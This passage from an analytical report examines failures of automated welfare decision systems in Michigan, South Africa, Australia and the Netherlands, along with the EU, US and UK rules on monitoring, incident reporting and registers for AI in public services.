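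The agency could have learned of the problem early from appeals. In February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals had confirmed the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A federal lawsuit in April 2015 followed the first wave of accusations, and the agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings less than four months later. The US Department of Labor also disallowed wage averaging.

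After it stopped using the software, the state took until August 2017 to finish reviewing the software's past decisions. It then refunded $20.8 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

### South Africa: the Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa pays a grant of R370 a month (about US$23) to working-age adults with little or no income. High Court judge Twala (2025) explains in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* how the social security agency, SASSA, vets applicants. Software looks for each applicant's name in government databases and checks with the bank whether more than R624 reached their account that month. A man whose sister sends him R700 for a relative's funeral would fail the bank check, because the software doesn't consider what the money was for. Someone else might fail the database check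 because an out-of-date record shows them receiving unemployment insurance.

Researchers estimated in October 2021 that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. If so, poor people were missing out on nearly R1.6 billion a month. But the researchers inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, without checking individual refusals. At the appeal hearing, the applicants' lawyer put the figure at up to 33% (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges historic judgment*). For a firmer answer, SASSA could have staff interview 400 randomly chosen people it had refused, which would estimate the share of refusals that were wrong to within about five percentage points.

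Even that sample would leave out people who never applied. From April 2022, people could apply only online. Applications fell from 15.8 million in March to 8.1 million in April, and approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69% in both months, so monitoring that rate alone would not have revealed the drop. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) attributes the drop in recipients to the new digital process. The process can be only part of the explanation, because the regulations that introduced it also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. The government raised the limit to R624 later that year, after a civil society group sued.

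Two organisations challenged the vetting in July 2023, and Twala ruled in their favour on 23 January 2025. He struck down the bank and database checks, the online-only rule, and a ban on new evidence in appeals. He defined income as money that people receive regularly from work, business or investments. He accepted that the government needs safeguards against fraud, and he didn't forbid automation in general.

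None of this has taken effect, because the government's appeal suspended the order (Daily Maverick, 2026). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About eight million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The checks have continued for more than five years since the 2021 estimate, and the people they wrongly excluded have received nothing under the ruling.

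The checks may also be spreading. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that sued, says the Treasury is pressing SASSA to use similar ones for children's, disability and old-age grants. If the government loses its appeal, it wants at least 12 months before the ruling takes effect, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*.

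The government's strongest argument is about scale. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that its lawyer said about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automation with staff would cause "administrative paralysis". But the organisations that sued want in-person applications offered alongside the online system. The Treasury also warned of costs of up to R139 billion a year, which includes raising the grant and the income limit.

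The government estimated that narrowing the definition of income would by itself cost up to R60 billion a year. That would pay for about 13.5 million more recipients, bringing the total well above the 18.3 million people the government thinks are eligible. The true cost is probably lower, although the number of eligible people also depends on what counts as income.

### What fixed rules can teach about AI

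Only the Dutch risk model used machine learning. Robodebt, MiDAS's averaging of wages and South Africa's bank and database checks followed fixed rules that people had written. These three cases therefore provide little evidence about problems specific to learned models, such as retraining on distorted records. Drift can also affect fixed rules, as it did in South Africa, where the databases were out of date.

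Inquiries and rulings are more useful for judging how agencies respond to errors. Simple arithmetic could have shown that Robodebt's calculations were wrong for people with uneven pay, yet the scheme continued for years. A fault in a learned model would usually be harder to find and easier to dispute, because the model may be right about most people and nobody can point to a single faulty line of code. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, a 2026 opinion piece, makes the fair point that humans chose Robodebt and automated data-matching made it possible.

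Mistakes may also be harder to correct with a learned model. Once lawyers established that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, Australia could cancel every debt that depended on it. If a learned model wrongly flags 30% of the people it selects, someone has to work out who they are, and many people will have lost the documents they need.

However, courts don't always need proof of individual mistakes to rule against a system. In February 2020, a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a separate system for identifying likely welfare and tax fraud. According to JUSTICE, the government had not disclosed its risk models even to the court, and the judges held that this lack of transparency violated the right to private life.

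### Why outcome data didn't bring earlier repairs

One explanation is that agencies counted their mistakes as successes. Money recovered was a proxy for errors corrected, but it also rose whenever someone paid a false debt. If the woman in the Robodebt example had paid her $5,525, the agency would have recorded the payment as a recovered overpayment. The government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching.

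After approvals fell in South Africa, the Treasury cut the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion, and later to R33.6 billion. Judge Twala concluded that the government had underspent because its rules kept eligible people out. Michigan's later refunds show that the state had collected at least $20.8 million on findings it couldn't support, but not that officials kept the system for the income. Savings explain less in the Netherlands, where politicians were reacting largely to a 2013 fraud scandal. Financial incentives can explain why an agency doesn't look for errors, but not why it carries on after someone points them out.

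The burden of proof explains more, and it played a part in all four cases. In Robodebt's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the agency. At that rate, about 520,000 of the 866,857 reviews then planned would have ended without any contact, and the software averaged people's income when they didn't respond. The agency had told people to keep payslips for six months, then asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. It also left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online.

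Dutch parents had to prove that they had paid every part of their share of childcare costs. Many people in Michigan didn't get proper notice of the accusation they were supposed to answer. South African applicants had to get the government's own databases corrected. These practices were unfair, and they also corrupted records that agencies might have learned from, because a suspicion was recorded as an established debt whenever a letter went unanswered. An agency that recorded these cases as "unknown" would at least know how many of its decisions nobody had confirmed.

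The idea that too few people appealed fits Michigan, where the final review covered more than 62,000 cases in which nobody had appealed. It doesn't fit South Africa, where people lodge about a million appeals a month, according to their lawyer, and lose 99% of them. If officials had judged accuracy by how often appeals succeeded, Michigan's system would have looked terrible and South Africa's nearly perfect. South African appeals rarely succeeded because applicants couldn't submit new evidence, so the tribunal checked the same kinds of records again and usually got the same answer. The government has since conceded in court that this process was too narrow.

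Successful appeals help only if someone acts on them. In 2017, Australian tribunal member Terry Carney ruled against Robodebt debts. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the agency didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where the case would have become public. It accepted its losses in the individual cases but rejected the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging other people's income. The official in charge of internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

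The Michigan agency also lost most appeals but did not reconsider everyone else's case until later. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court supported the tax authority, so better tracking of cases the authority lost would not have helped while parents were losing. In South Africa, a lawsuit led to the higher income limit in 2022, but it changed only the point the parties settled.

Legal warnings mattered most in Australia, where officials did more than discount them. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that averaging would need a change in the law. The proposal that reached the cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and said that no such change was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that one had intentionally misled DSS staff while they prepared the proposal, and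 that the other had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017.

The ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints against government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law. Barnold Law (2021) quotes a summary of its eight recommendations, which included clearer letters, more help for vulnerable people and better use of complaints "for continuous improvement". The agency accepted all eight, but carrying them out would not necessarily have stopped it from demanding money that people didn't owe.

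Departments were also slow to share further legal advice. DSS received outside advice in August 2018 and didn't pass it on urgently to the department that ran Robodebt, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. When the Solicitor-General gave the decisive advice a year later, that department took six weeks to share it with DSS. The Dutch authority failed to act on its own lawyer's advice in 2017. There is no comparable evidence about lawyers in Michigan. In South Africa, the government is openly defending its reading of the law, and the appeal court may agree with it. But SASSA's own reports had called the bank check a "blunt instrument", so officials knew about the practical problem.

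Officials in each of these cases could have discovered that something was wrong without a large data set. If Michigan's staff had checked 50 of the computer's fraud findings at random, about 47 would probably have failed the check. Australia ran pilots but extended the scheme without properly evaluating them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention, that the tribunal publish significant first-level decisions, and that department heads have a legal duty to help the ombudsman. These measures directly address the Australian failures but would help less in a case like the Dutch one, where the courts accepted the harmful rule.

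### Did people make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of automation can reply that officials also make mistakes, as the Dutch case shows. Staff there enforced an extreme rule against parents who had no automated finding against them. Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased in choosing whom to investigate. A fair test would compare each automated system's error rate with the rate before the system was introduced, but none of the four agencies appears to have published a comparable earlier rate.

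In Michigan, the agency reversed 93% of the findings made by computer alone and 47.5% of those that involved staff. Staff may have prevented some false accusations, but the two groups could also have contained different kinds of cases. Staff, like the computer, had relied on averaged wages. Reversals for other reasons amount to about 13% of the cases reviewed. That gives a rough idea of how much of the error came from the averaging rule, whether staff or the computer applied it, but it can't show how staff would have performed on the computer's cases.

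Before Robodebt, Australian officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay dates. They used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the inquiry's report as quoted by LSJ. Robodebt's first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, or about 289,000 a year. The officials' error rate is unknown, but if they had wrongly raised debts in 10% of their files, they would have made about 2,000 mistakes a year. The same error rate under Robodebt would have produced about 29,000.

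The error rate would probably have risen as well, because officials had focused on files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Real overpayments were almost certainly less common among the remaining files, and a lower base rate raises the false discovery rate.

South Africa's grant was digital from the start, so there is no earlier manual system to compare it with. SASSA already takes in-person applications for other grants. It could let a random group of new applicants apply for this one in person and have staff ask about any deposit that caused a refusal. That would show how many eligible people the automated checks exclude, how many mistakes staff make instead, and how much the extra work costs.

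## Registers and reporting duties: what operators must record and disclose

Researchers can count driverless car crashes because US regulators require companies to report them under the Standing General Order, but they can't compare Robodebt's error rate with that of the officials who did the work before, because nobody published the officials' rate. Laws and administrative rules determine much of what operators record, who sees it and whether anyone has to act on it. Most of the rules for AI in public services require operators to describe their systems or report serious harm, and few require them to report what usually happens to the people affected.

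| Regime | Who records | Who sees it | What triggers action | Outcomes for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring after sale | The system's supplier | The supplier, and authorities that ask | Signs that the system no longer meets legal requirements | Not specifically required |
| EU incident reports | The supplier, or the user if it can't reach the supplier | National authorities and the European Commission | Death, serious harm or a serious breach of rights | Serious cases only |
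| EU database | Suppliers and public bodies | Mostly the public | Nothing automatic | No |
| US medical device reports | Makers and hospitals | The FDA and, in large part, the public | Certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions | Individual events |
| UK transparency records | Central government departments | The public | Nothing automatic | Not required |
| US federal inventory | Federal agencies | Mostly the public | Failure to meet minimum rules for high-impact uses | Agencies monitor them but needn't list results |

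### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. Under the Act, a system's provider is the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market or into service, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. A city that builds its own welfare model, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer.

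The European Commission's *Article 72*, a copy of the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. A provider could probably do this with process measures alone, so an agency that wants to know how many people wrongly lost their benefits will have to count them on its own initiative.

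The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. That last duty would remove one obstacle to complaints.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for a benefits office, because a claimant who loses her payments in January might not win her appeal until November. If the agency has deleted the log by then, nobody can connect the mistake to the model's score. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose arguably means that benefits agencies must keep logs for longer, but each deployer has to work that out for itself, and data protection law may give it reason to delete them sooner.

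### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incidents happen. Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives a provider 15 days to report after learning of an incident, or 10 if someone has died. The limit is two days for disrupted infrastructure and for breaches that harm people across several member states. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders may never be able to study them as researchers have studied Waymo's crashes.

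The law gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to explain these duties. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Under its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers should report rights breaches only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity.

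This threshold makes sense because it keeps authorities from receiving more reports than they can handle, but it works only if somebody has already found the pattern. Suppose a model wrongly stops 1,000 people's payments in a year, and 700 of them are migrants. Each person sees one mistake, which is too small to report on its own. The agency would recognise a reportable incident only after comparing outcomes for migrants and other recipients, which the monitoring duty doesn't specifically require.

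The draft also requires a causal link, meaning the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the AI's failure. A doctor may be able to show this for a scan that the software plainly misread. Showing it for a risk score is much harder, because one patient's bad outcome doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong.

Another limit is that the draft covers foreseeable misuse but leaves out incidents caused by unexpected user errors. Such errors were rare but unusually harmful in the US device reports that Lyell and colleagues reviewed. If providers interpret "unexpected" broadly, authorities will hear little about some of the most harmful events.

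Providers must tell the authorities before they alter a system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident. The European Commission's draft lists software updates among the changes that could do this. The rule should make it easier to establish what went wrong, and it needn't delay an urgent repair by much because providers don't need the authorities' approval.

### What the EU duties leave out

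Many of the failures in hospitals, on roads and in benefits offices would fall outside the incident rules:

- Makers of medical devices report deaths and injuries under separate EU device law. Only breaches of fundamental rights come under the AI Act's reporting duty.
- Motor vehicles have their own legislation, so a driverless car that hit a child would not produce a report under the Act.
- Software that follows fixed rules may not count as AI at all. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* quotes it, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

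Under that definition, the Act's reporting duties would probably not cover an EU version of Robodebt, Michigan's wage averaging or South Africa's bank check, even though these systems did far more damage than Amsterdam's machine-learning model. Other laws would still apply. For example, a Dutch court stopped SyRI on human rights grounds years before the Act existed.

Splitting reports between authorities also has a drawback, because evidence about one problem can end up in two places. If an imaging tool misses more tumours in women than in men, reports of the resulting injuries go to the device regulator, while the unequal treatment may be a matter for a different body. The Act requires the authority that receives a rights report to inform the national bodies that protect those rights, but someone still has to combine the two sets of reports.

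### When the EU rules start

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). These rules apply to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefit claims, from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. They apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

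It is less clear when providers must start reporting incidents. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only one chapter of the Act. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents are in another chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the reporting duty. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk have been postponed. Until they apply, it is unclear which systems a provider would have to report on, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

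Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The rules give this date in a paragraph about existing systems, so a welfare model launched in 2028 should have to comply from its first day. The law firm Cooley (2026), however, presents 2030 as the deadline for every high-risk system meant for public authorities.

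The exemption could discourage suppliers from fixing faulty models. A supplier might learn from overturned decisions in 2028 that its older model treats some claimants unfairly. If it redesigns the model, it may have to meet the full requirements at once instead of waiting until 2030. The effect depends largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change in design.

The monitoring rules have become looser too. The Commission was due to adopt a compulsory template for monitoring plans, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems have to comply. The European Union says this will let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. The change will also make their results harder to compare.

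### Pre-approved changes to US medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the maker has also had the option of submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again.

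Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding on head scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software for new scanners but not to extend its use to children.

1. Hospitals with a new scanner complain about missed bleeds. The company investigates and finds that the software catches 82% of bleeds on that scanner, compared with 93% on older ones.
2. It collects scans from the new machines and pays experts to label them. It retrains the software on some and keeps the rest for testing.
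3. The plan requires a test on at least 200 bleeds from the new scanner. The lower end of the 95% interval must be above 85%, and performance on older scanners must not fall.
4. The new version catches 182 of the 200 bleeds, or 91%, with an interval from about 86% to 95%. It does as well as before on older scanners.
5. The company releases the update and documents the results.

Whether the update passes depends partly on how many bleeds the company tests. If it had tested only 50 and caught 46, its score would have been slightly higher, at 92%, but the interval would have started at about 81% and the update would have failed.

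Retraining is fairly safe here because the software doesn't affect whether a scan shows a bleed. Acting on a sepsis score, however, changes the outcomes. A plan that let a maker refit such a score to routine records would permit in advance the naive updating that Liley and colleagues warn about. The FDA could avoid this by requiring data from a hold-out set of patients.

The FDA's rules on monitoring are less developed. The agency can require monitoring for a particular device, but no general rule makes manufacturers track how accurate their AI is in hospitals. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes a shift from a proposed pathway for adaptive algorithms to detailed recommendations for a device's whole life, but the guidance that covers monitoring was still a draft in October 2026.

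In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked what should trigger closer evaluation, how makers respond when performance gets worse, and which methods work best for using clinical outcomes in model updates. These are the right questions, but the FDA stated that the request doesn't propose any change of policy, and the discussion paper on generative AI that followed in August 2026 doesn't propose one either.

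### Government registers

The EU is building a public database of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* site is labelled "POC" (proof of concept). Public bodies will have to register each high-risk system they use, and they will not be allowed to use one that its provider has failed to register.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what register entries must contain. Providers describe the system's purpose, the data it uses and how it works. Before using a system, public bodies assess its effects on fundamental rights and privacy, and they add summaries of these assessments to the entry. Entries have no field for error rates, complaints, overturned decisions or incidents. They must show whether a system has been recalled, but the public may not learn what went wrong.

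The European Commission's *Article 49* places entries for policing, migration and asylum in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Public bodies working in these areas don't have to submit the two summaries. Outside scrutiny would be especially useful here because people affected by these systems often have little power to challenge a decision. The usual reason for secrecy is that publicity could help people evade the police. That is a stronger reason to withhold how a system works than to withhold how often it is wrong.

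A provider can also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but it still has to register the system and say which exemption it relies on. Since the 2026 changes, it no longer has to include a summary of its reasons, though authorities can ask for them.

The UK's register covers a wider range of software, including simple algorithms. Since 2024, government policy, though not statute, has required central departments to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Departments were slow to comply, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. A record describes the tool, its data, its risks and the role of staff, but departments don't have to report what happened to people.

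In November 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government does not centrally track the use of AI models. If a supplier found a dangerous fault in a model, the government would therefore have to ask each department whether any of its services relied on that model. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) found similar gaps in the government's wider digital plans, which have no overarching measures of success.

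The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in 2022 but did not legally require public bodies to use it. Such a register can mislead readers, as Amsterdam's outdated entry for its Smart Check pilot shows. Nobody was required to add the pilot's results.

The US federal inventory goes further for high-impact uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Rules issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 require agencies to test such systems before use, assess their likely impact, monitor them for harm, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The agency that wants the system also judges whether it complies. The rules don't cover states or counties, so they would not have applied to Michigan's fraud software and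 don't apply to Allegheny County's screening tool.

### Whether registers lead to corrections

Few, if any, of the best-known corrections began with a register. Outside researchers exposed the faults in Epic's sepsis model, journalists exposed those in New York's chatbot, and Amsterdam found Smart Check's in its own pilot. These cases suggest that corrections depend on evidence of error, which most register entries don't contain. They don't prove that registers are useless, because many such faults were outside the relevant register's scope or were found before it existed.

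A register entry describing how a system works can be enough to expose a fault in a fixed rule. If Australia had published an entry describing Robodebt's income averaging, any welfare lawyer could have seen the problem in 2015. But a description of Smart Check would not have revealed that its bias had reversed in live use, because that depended on how real applicants fared.

Registers would be more useful if agencies also used them to report each year how many decisions a system influenced, how many of those decisions they reversed on appeal, and how many mistakes they found in a random sample. The sample matters because appeals alone can be misleading, as they were in South Africa.

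### The case against heavier duties

The main objection to these duties is their cost. The European Union justified its delay by saying that compliance was more burdensome than expected. It blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. These are reasons for clearer rules and more time, but they don't show that recording outcomes is too expensive. White & Case points out that the delay doesn't materially reduce the work businesses have to do.

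Checking outcomes can cost little compared with building a system. If an agency reviews 300 randomly chosen decisions a year and each review takes two hours, the work takes 600 hours, or about a third of one full-time job. A national benefits agency can afford that, but a small town or a rural hospital could struggle to, which is one reason for the dispute over whether hospitals or manufacturers should monitor medical AI. Basing the duties on the number of people affected would partly address the burden on small operators.

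More reporting could also bury important cases among trivial ones. The European Commission's draft gives this as a reason for limiting reports to serious incidents. But authorities could collect routine errors as yearly totals and require individual reports only for serious cases. The aviation industry learns a great deal from minor faults by pooling them this way.

Delay is a harder objection to answer, because holding up a useful system can also lead to deaths or waste money. This is a reason against long approval processes before launch, but a much weaker one against duties to record what happens afterwards, since recording need not delay anything. Pre-approved change plans also show that a regulator can allow faster updates in return for agreed tests.

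Privacy is a constraint because outcome records contain diagnoses, debts and family troubles. Publishing only totals avoids most of the risk, unless a group is so small that readers could identify someone in it. But an agency can't compare error rates by ethnicity or disability without holding that information about individuals, and a lack of such data limited the UK's bias checks on its model for benefit advances.

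Under the 2026 changes, EU law lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data won't do. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their own future inputs. An agency that uses sensitive data this way must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects people, but it could make it harder to confirm that the correction lasts. Amsterdam discovered that its reweighting had failed only when it used the model on new applicants, and an agency in the same position would have to collect the sensitive data again to notice the failure.
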